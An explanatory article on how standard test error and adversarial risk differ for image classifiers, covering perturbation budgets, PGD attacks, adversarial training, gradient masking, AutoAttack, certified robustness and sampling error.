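# Standard test error and adversarial risk: two measures of a classifier, and when they disagree

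## What standard test error and adversarial risk measure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck"; a spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers today learn from examples. Developers collect inputs whose correct labels they know, fit the program to some of them (the training set) and keep the rest as a held-out test set. The classifier's standard test error is the share of the test set that it gets wrong.

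Standard test error describes unaltered inputs and gives no information about inputs that somebody has changed to cause a mistake. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, changed its answer to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong when an opponent may first change each one within a stated limit.

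Standard test error and adversarial risk can differ greatly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step alteration of each digit. Its standard test error was therefore 0.8%, and its adversarial risk was at least 93.6%.

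### The two definitions

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label, with the pair (x, y) drawn at random from the population on which the classifier will work. Standard error is the probability of a wrong answer:

R_std = P( f(x) ≠ y )

The fraction of test examples a classifier gets wrong is an estimate of its standard test error. If it gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way.

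Adversarial risk is the probability that a wrong answer lies within reach:

R_adv(ε) = P( some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y )

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, describe this definition as a game in which the developer first fixes the classifier. The opponent then inspects the classifier and the particular input, and picks a change to suit that input. Because the definition requires only that "some" harmful change exist, an input counts against the classifier however hard that change may be to find. Error rates measured with an actual attack are therefore at or below the true risk, apart from sampling error. The label y stays that of the original input, a convention that *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) presents alongside two alternatives.

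### The perturbation budget

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the size of a change is measured. For images, the measure is usually one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the opponent alter every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values), so an ℓ2 budget lets the opponent make a few large changes or many tiny ones.

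*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, uses budgets that were already in use in the field. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Computers store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range.

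A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255 lets an opponent change every value by 8 levels. With values scaled from 0 to 1, that change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An opponent with that ℓ2 budget can change one value by 127 levels, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a low adversarial risk under one does not guarantee a low risk under the other.

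The budget also has to be small enough that the label stays correct. Croce and colleagues use thresholds at which no allowed change should alter an image's correct class. Mądry and colleagues point out that a far larger budget, which lets an opponent change every pixel value by more than half the range, would allow any image to be turned into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, every classifier would then have an adversarial risk of at least 90%, however good it was.

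### Adversarial risk as a distribution of distances

For each input, let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, with d = 0 if it is wrong already. An opponent with budget ε succeeds exactly when d is no larger than ε, so

R_adv(ε) = P( d ≤ ε )

If five images are at distances of 0, 1/255, 3/255, 3/255 and 10/255 from their nearest mistakes, adversarial risk is 20% at a budget ε of zero, 40% at 1/255, 80% at 3/255 and 100% at 10/255. At zero the opponent can't change the input, so adversarial risk equals standard error, R_adv(0) = R_std. It never falls as ε grows, since a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allowed. The curve of adversarial risk against ε is the cumulative distribution of each input's distance to its nearest mistake. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting this whole curve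 instead of a single point.

Comparing two classifiers at a single budget ε can mislead, because their curves may cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimated such curves for 30 image classifiers with defences against attack and found that rankings depended heavily on the budget. When they moved ε away from the RobustBench value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet classifiers shifted by at least two under ℓ∞. A claim that one classifier is more robust than another is therefore incomplete without a norm and a budget.

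A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Göpfert and colleagues give formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, for the distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer flips. The ℓ2 distance is the size of the total divided by the ℓ2 length of the weights, and the ℓ∞ distance is the size of the total divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose all 3,072 weights are 1 and a correctly classified image has a total of 60. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, its ℓ2 distance is 60/55.4, or 1.08, so no change within the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 can flip the answer. Its ℓ∞ distance is 60/3,072, or about 5/255, so a change within the budget of 8/255 can flip it.

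The arithmetic also shows how an invisible change can have a large effect, because thousands of tiny changes in the right direction add up. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear classifiers. But this similarity is limited. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of adversarial risk against budget. The curve's shape can change completely when the decision boundary is curved. When they placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, the ℓ2 curve jumped from zero to one at a single budget, while the ℓ∞ curve rose in steps.

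### Standard error plus boundary error

An input can add to adversarial risk in two ways. The classifier may be wrong on it as it stands, in which case the opponent has nothing to do, and doing nothing is within any budget. Or the classifier may be right on it as it stands and wrong after some allowed change. No input belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add:

R_adv(ε) = R_std + R_bdy(ε)

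Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second term boundary error because it counts correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches. The difference in adversarial risk between two classifiers is the difference in their standard errors plus the difference in their boundary errors. A fall in standard error therefore lowers adversarial risk unless boundary error rises by at least as much.

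A hypothetical example shows how unequal the terms of the sum can be. Two models are tested on the same 10,000 images, against an adversary with full knowledge of both models and a fixed perturbation budget.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images wrong as they are | 1,000 | 400 |
| Images right, but wrong after some allowed change | 3,000 | 9,100 |
| Images right after every allowed change | 6,000 | 500 |
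| Standard test error | 10% | 4% |
| Boundary error | 30% | 91% |
| Adversarial risk | 40% | 95% |

Model B has the lower standard test error, with 600 fewer mistakes than model A. But the opponent can turn 6,100 more of model B's correct answers into mistakes, so its adversarial risk is 55 percentage points higher. Model B could have had up to 3,600 vulnerable images without its adversarial risk exceeding model A's. Model B's adversarial risk is lower than model A's at a budget of zero and higher at the budget used here, so the two risk curves cross somewhere in between. Against an opponent with a small enough budget, model B would be better on both measures.

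Boundary error can never exceed 1 − R_std, since it counts only correct answers. A more accurate classifier has more correct answers to lose. Zhang and colleagues built a case that uses up the whole allowance. They cut the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and gave neighbouring stripes opposite labels. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has a standard error of 0% and an adversarial risk of 100%, since a move of ε from any point reaches the next stripe. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere scores 50% on both measures: it has no decision boundary, and hence no boundary error. (The move also carries the point into a region where the true label differs, so the 100% depends on judging the answer by the original label.)

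### Projected gradient descent

To estimate adversarial risk, a tester has to search for harmful changes to an image. There are too many possible changes to try them all, since even if each of the image's 3,072 pixel values could only go up or down by 8 levels, the number of combinations would have more than 900 digits. The usual method is to follow the gradient of the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how fast.

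Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step: change every pixel value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Its update under an ℓ∞ budget is

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_old, y)) )

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, α is the step size, the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the image, and Π brings the result back within the budget. Step by step:

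1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the classifier gets the resulting image wrong.

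With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value that started at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If a step takes it from 127 to 129, step 4 returns it to 128. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method raises the loss, which is the same as descending on the loss with its sign reversed.

PGD may miss the highest loss because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and the search can stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely find a much higher loss. Their experiment cannot rule out a rare, isolated higher peak that gradients do not lead to.

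### Training against the attack

Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training inputs small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, replaces each input's loss with the worst loss the opponent can cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ its size in the chosen norm, and E the average over inputs and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the developer's. The maximum sits inside the average because the opponent picks a separate change for each input. In practice one round of training goes as follows:

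1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the classifier as it currently is.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Take the next batch, and attack it afresh against the adjusted classifier.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the parameters being adjusted. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and step 2 finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a neural network attacked with PGD, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

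The result of this training depends on the strength of the attack in step 2 and the size of the network. Networks trained with the one-step method at a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of altered images it produces but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD, much like the "positive everywhere" classifier of the striped line.

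For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network using seven PGD steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8. The network had a standard test error of 12.7%, against 4.8% for a network of the same design trained on unaltered images. A 20-step PGD attack raised its error to 54.2%. By the decomposition, its boundary error was at least 41.5%, so the opponent could overturn nearly half of its correct answers. This was a large improvement on ordinary training, but Mądry and colleagues still called it "far from satisfactory".

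### When the worst case matters

The most obvious reason to care about adversarial risk is that some inputs come from people who benefit when the classifier fails. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the examples of malware authors, spammers, and advertisers trying to get past an ad-blocker. If a spam filter has a standard test error of 1%, but senders can work out which messages pass and send more of those, its error rate in use will soon rise above 1%.

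Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to measure adversarial risk even when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding any failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures may reveal the difference. This matters in uses where a single catastrophic error is unacceptable. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) see a problem with relying on averages in such uses, because a low expected error can still allow a catastrophic one.

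The case for measuring adversarial risk is weaker where real attackers have easier options than small changes to pixels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the threats that papers on defences usually cite. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers compose images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to, and pirates who stream a boxing match crop the picture visibly because their viewers do not mind. They could not find one compelling real case in which the attacker needed a change that people cannot distinguish from the original. They also doubted that a stop-sign classifier would be better if it resisted tiny changes more but made more errors on ordinary signs.

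Carlini and colleagues accept that small norm budgets represent real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an opponent with more freedom. This argument is sound when real attackers can also make the tiny changes, but not when they can't reach the system's inputs or internals. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), attackers of network intrusion detectors have no access to the model's gradients, and the features they would need to alter depend closely on one another. In that setting, a high adversarial risk computed with full access is weak evidence of danger from intruders, and a developer would have little reason to accept more errors on ordinary traffic to reduce it.

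Even against a real opponent, adversarial risk takes the worst case only over changes to each input and then averages over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, a figure that doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack or how small a change would be enough. An operator who cares about particular inputs, such as the faces of a few people on a watch list, needs to know the smallest change that would cause a misclassification for each one. For an operator more worried about random changes than deliberate attacks, adversarial risk may be too strict, since it counts an input as an error if even one change within the budget causes a misclassification. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes an intermediate standard, which requires a classifier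 to withstand all but a small fraction of the changes within the budget.

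## Estimating adversarial risk: five defences tested again with stronger attacks

A classifier's error rate on held-out images may be above or below its true standard error by chance, but it is right on average. The error rate under an attack underestimates adversarial risk on average, because an attack can miss harmful changes to an image but can't find ones that don't exist.

Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall obscurity. For a classifier with parameters θ and an attack A,

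obscurity(θ, A) = adversarial risk(θ) − measured adversarial error(θ, A)

Nobody can compute obscurity directly, because it depends on the unknown true risk, but a second, stronger attack gives a lower bound. If the error is 25% under attack A and 100% under attack B, the classifier's obscurity to A is at least 75 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues used this method on five published defences and found that nearly all the apparent robustness of four of them was obscurity.

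### An attack that needs no gradients

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and some defences leave it without a usable one. JPEG compression rounds numbers, for example, so a very small change to an image often leaves the compressed version exactly as it was. The gradient is then zero, although a slightly larger change would have an effect. For such cases Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from 1992 that estimates a gradient from the classifier's outputs alone. It tries to lower the margin J(x), which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative J means a mistake. One step goes as follows:

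1. Draw a random pattern v that has +1 or −1 for every pixel value.
2. Compute J at x + cv and at x − cv, where c is a small number.
3. Multiply v by [J(x + cv) − J(x − cv)] / 2c. The result is a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates from many random patterns, and move the image in the direction that lowers J.
5. Bring the image back within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and J = 3x₁ + x₂. The pattern (1, 1) gives the estimate (4, 4), and the pattern (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), the true gradient.

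A real image has thousands of pixel values, so a few patterns give a poor estimate. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns per step and evaluated the classifier twice for each. They also tried smaller numbers on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. The attack left the network with 29% accuracy at 256 patterns per step, 2% at 2,048 and 0% at 8,192. Testing with only 256 patterns would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

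### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracy under attack, which is one minus the measured adversarial error. The "first test" column comes from Uesato and colleagues' reruns of the kind of attack each defence's developers had used, so its figures differ slightly from the published ones. All budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm, with 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | First test | Stronger test | Stronger attack |
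|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% | Gradient steps over random draws |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% | SPSA in addition to PGD |

The high-level guided denoiser is a network that cleans up an image before the classifier sees it. It won a 2017 competition for defences in which attackers did not know which defence they faced. In their strongest test, a transfer attack, its developers computed harmful changes against the classifier alone, then fed the altered images to the denoiser and classifier together. But the denoiser is also a neural network with a usable gradient, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single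 network, which reduced accuracy to zero.

The runner-up in the same competition resized and padded each image by random amounts, so that an attacker could not know which version the classifier would receive. The attack in the original test was averaged over 21 fixed resizing patterns, so the changes it found could fit those 21 and fail on others. Uesato and colleagues drew new random patterns throughout the attack and looked for changes that worked on average across them.

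PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is, to push each input towards more probable images before classifying it. This takes many small steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through them. SPSA avoids this problem because it uses only the final output. The figure of 10% is rougher than the others because the attack took so much computation that Uesato and colleagues ran it on only 100 images, and because they attacked their own faster version of PixelDefend. They also suspected that a longer search would find more mistakes.

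Only adversarial training kept its accuracy. The network was 51% accurate under SPSA alone and 47% accurate under PGD, so SPSA was the weaker attack. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD comes close to the worst case on such networks.

The researchers had picked the other four defences because they expected these to hide mistakes from the original attacks, so four out of five does not estimate how often published tests go wrong. But the results do show how far a weak attack can distort a comparison between standard error and adversarial risk. The opponent could overturn every one of the denoiser's correct answers. Under the transfer attack, though, the denoiser's accuracy was almost the same as on unaltered images, so the two measures seemed to agree and boundary error seemed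 close to zero.

A weak attack can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. A classifier's measured error is its true risk minus its obscurity, so it can look better than another purely because its mistakes are harder to find. In the first tests on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend was 28 points more accurate than adversarial training, but under SPSA it was about 41 points less accurate.

### Gradient masking

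Researchers call it gradient masking when a classifier gives an attacker no useful gradient but still has harmful changes within reach. It can happen by accident, even in a plain network with no added components. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way. A network gives each class a score z and converts the scores into probabilities p. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the correct class y, and its gradient with respect to the image is

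∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero.

If a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2 and the only other class a score of 0, the correct class has a probability of 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, so its true adversarial risk stays the same. But the wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD hardly reduced accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make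 the attack work.

The definitions imply several patterns, and an attack is probably failing if the measured error breaks any of them. An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should normally find at least as many mistakes. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. The error should never fall as the budget grows, and on ten equally common classes it should reach at least 90% once the budget is large enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. An attack can pass all these checks and still miss mistakes.

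Even *TRADES*, a widely used relative of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates, according to work by Li and colleagues that *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The remedy in each of the four failures was an adaptive attack, which targets the whole system that produces the answer, including any cleaning step and any randomness. If the system can reject suspicious inputs, the attack must also get past that check. Uesato and colleagues tried this on a detector that used a generative model to flag improbable images. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the images that PGD had altered without taking the detector into account. They then added the image's improbability to the quantity that PGD was minimising. The classifier still misclassified the new images, the generative model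 rated them as more probable than the originals, and the detector caught none of them.

Adaptive evaluation is hard to standardise because it depends on the tester's skill and effort. A developer who has spent months on a defence may also be reluctant to break it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tried to set a minimum standard with a checklist. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds, and confirm that each has run long enough to converge. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, so they built AutoAttack to leave testers no settings to choose.

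### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as a mistake if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the first after 22 of its 100 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best image so far.
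- **APGD with a targeted loss** tries to push the image into each of nine chosen wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all scores by 100 changes nothing.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 random trial changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

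Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published networks without adapting it to any of them. In 48 cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. These networks came from recent conference papers, so they are better evidence of how often evaluations had gone wrong than the five hand-picked defences are.

Three of the CIFAR-10 networks show why the set needs different kinds of attack: the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, and the networks from Pang and colleagues and from Xiao and colleagues. All figures are accuracy in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

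| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The first attack alone would put the boundary error of the network from Pang and colleagues at 4 points. Its true boundary error is 93.5 points, the maximum possible. On the network from Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search beat both versions of PGD, which is one of the warning signs above. The four attacks together lowered accuracy further than the best single attack because they succeeded on different images. On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave results within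 a point of each other, and the full set lowered the reported figure by only 3 points.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Even on ordinary networks, it does not always find the most mistakes. It improved on the published figure in 48 of 49 cases, but in the other, the original developers had restarted PGD 180 times and got an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. It needs changes for classifiers with a random component, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, whose altered images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. A fixed set of attacks also cannot include a term for a detector that its designers had never seen.

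Some current defences clean images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Like PixelDefend, they use a long chain of steps, but they also add randomness. Kassis and colleagues, cited in *Auto-ART*, found that developers had overstated the robustness of these defences by computing gradients incorrectly and testing only one random run per image.

### Errors in the attack software

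*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, and RobustBench uses it. But results also depend on how the attack is implemented and configured, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also stresses. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) measured how much with AttackBench, which compares 102 attack implementations on nine networks under the same limit on computation.

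For each network, Cinà and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget under each attack, then took the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each budget. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its own curve and this lowest curve, and is perfect when the two coincide. On CIFAR-10, the version of APGD in the AdvLib software library scored 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, scored 26%. The researchers attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some programs also return the last image an attack tried instead of the best one it found.

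Two laboratories could therefore both report using "APGD" at the same budget and get very different figures for the same classifier. Even a perfect optimality score does not rule out obscurity, because the lowest curve also comes from attacks, and all 102 of them may have missed the same mistakes.

### Upper bounds from proofs

Attacks can only show that adversarial risk is at least a certain size. To show that it is at most a certain size, a tester needs a proof, for each image, that no allowed change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. On the same test images,

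1 − accuracy under attack ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

Prach and Lampert (2025) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that computing the exact adversarial risk of a general neural network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large networks. Two approaches avoid this problem by changing the classifier so that its risk is easy to prove.

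**Randomised smoothing** classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability p₁ among the noisy copies and the runner-up has p₂, no change with an ℓ2 length below

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The formula works because moving the image by a distance d shifts each converted value by at most d/σ. The leader can lose at most d/σ and the runner-up can gain at most d/σ, so a short move can't close the gap between them. With σ = 1/8, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.16, enough for the commonly used ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14. Probabilities of 80% and 20% give only 0.105, so the proof fails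 at that budget, though the image may still be safe.

The guarantee covers the vote, not the underlying network. It holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the tester must estimate p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of copies. Smoothing is also slow because it usually takes several thousand predictions per image, as Prach and Lampert note.

**1-Lipschitz networks** need only one. The list of class scores never moves further, in ℓ2 distance, than the image does. Developers build each layer so that it cannot stretch distances, for example with matrices that only rotate or reflect, and so the whole network cannot stretch them either. If the image moves by d, the leading score can fall while the runner-up rises, but the gap between them shrinks by at most √2 · d. The predicted class therefore cannot change if the image moves by less than the gap divided by √2. At a budget of 36/255,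 a gap of 0.20 is enough.

Without the guarantee on stretching, the size of the gap doesn't show how robust an answer is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, which disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's answer was guaranteed up to a distance of 0.24.

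*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a 1-Lipschitz network, BRONet-M, which has a standard accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Adversarial risk lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 23.9% and 30.1% |
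| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 30.3% and 44.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 37.4% and 59.6% |

The range widens from 6 to 22 points as the budget grows. The figures don't show how much of the width comes from mistakes that AutoAttack missed and how much from safe images that the method could not prove safe. If two classifiers' ranges overlap, the ranges don't establish which has the lower adversarial risk, even if one does better under attack.

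Much narrower ranges are possible. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 network to be easier to check with a verifier, a program that searches for a proof of robustness for each image. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network's certified accuracy was 35.8% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.7%, so its adversarial risk on the test images is known to within one percentage point. However, its standard accuracy was only 53.7%.

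Adversarial training usually gives higher measured accuracy than training for certification, but no useful upper bound on adversarial risk. Melis and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained each way, at a budget of 2/255. The adversarially trained network was more accurate both on unaltered images (88.7% to 79.2%) and under AutoAttack (72.4% to 68.4%). The verifier proved 65.1% of test images safe for the network trained for certification, but failed on all ten images tried with the adversarially trained one, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Those failures are not evidence that the network is vulnerable, but its user has to rely on AutoAttack having missed few adversarial examples. A user who wants a guarantee instead has to accept the certified network's lower accuracy on both measures.

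Proofs of robustness can also fail, because the program that carries them out may contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the code of one well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but more than the remaining 1.58% had adversarial examples within the certified distance. A common weak point is the procedure that estimates how much a layer can stretch distances. The estimate rises towards the true value, so stopping early makes it too low and the certified radius too large. If a layer stretches distances by 1.25 and the program assumes 1, it overstates the radius by a quarter. Brau and colleagues also raise the risk of errors from reduced-precision arithmetic in *LipNeXt* (2026), a design that extends 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters. Running an attack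 on certified images takes little compute and can expose such errors, since a single adversarial example within the certified radius proves that the certificate is wrong.

### Sampling error and attack bias

Both measures also carry ordinary sampling error, because the test images are only a sample. If a classifier gets a share p of n images wrong, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

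A standard test error of 4% on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of ± 0.4 points. Testers often run computationally demanding attacks on fewer images, as Uesato and colleagues did with 1,000 for most of their defences. An adversarial error of 40% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of ± 3 points, nearly eight times as wide. For PixelDefend, with about 90% error on 100 images, the margin is ± 6 points, still much smaller than the fall in accuracy from 75% to 10%.

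The first interval probably contains the true standard error, provided that nobody used the test images to choose or tune the classifier. The second probably contains the error that the same attack would cause on the whole population of images, which differs from adversarial risk. If a tester had run the transfer attack against the guided denoiser on ten million images and again found an error of 25%, the interval would be 25% ± 0.03 percentage points, but the true adversarial risk would still be close to 100%.

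Shortening an evaluation can affect both kinds of error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, left out FAB and cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40. Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 doubles the margin around an error of 40% from about 1 point to 2, which the formula accounts for. The shorter attack can only lower the measured error, by an amount that the formula does not include. The paper justifies using fewer steps on the grounds that most vulnerable images are misclassified within the first few. This is plausible for networks with informative gradients but doubtful for those that mask them.

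An interval for adversarial risk itself needs an attack to set the lower limit and a proof to set the upper limit. For BRONet-M at 36/255, these limits are 23.9% and 30.1%. Allowing for sampling error on the 10,000 test images widens the range to 23.1% to 31.0%. Testing more images would narrow it by at most 0.8 percentage points at the bottom and 0.9 at the top. Narrowing the remaining 6.2 points would take a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

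## Eighteen ImageNet classifiers: higher accuracy, smaller distance to a mistake

Between 2012 and 2017, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56.9% for AlexNet to 82.7% for NASNet. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined whether this progress had made networks easier to attack. They tested 18 well-known networks, all trained on unaltered images, and concluded that the more accurate ones generally fail after smaller changes to an image. Later studies of many more networks often found the opposite.

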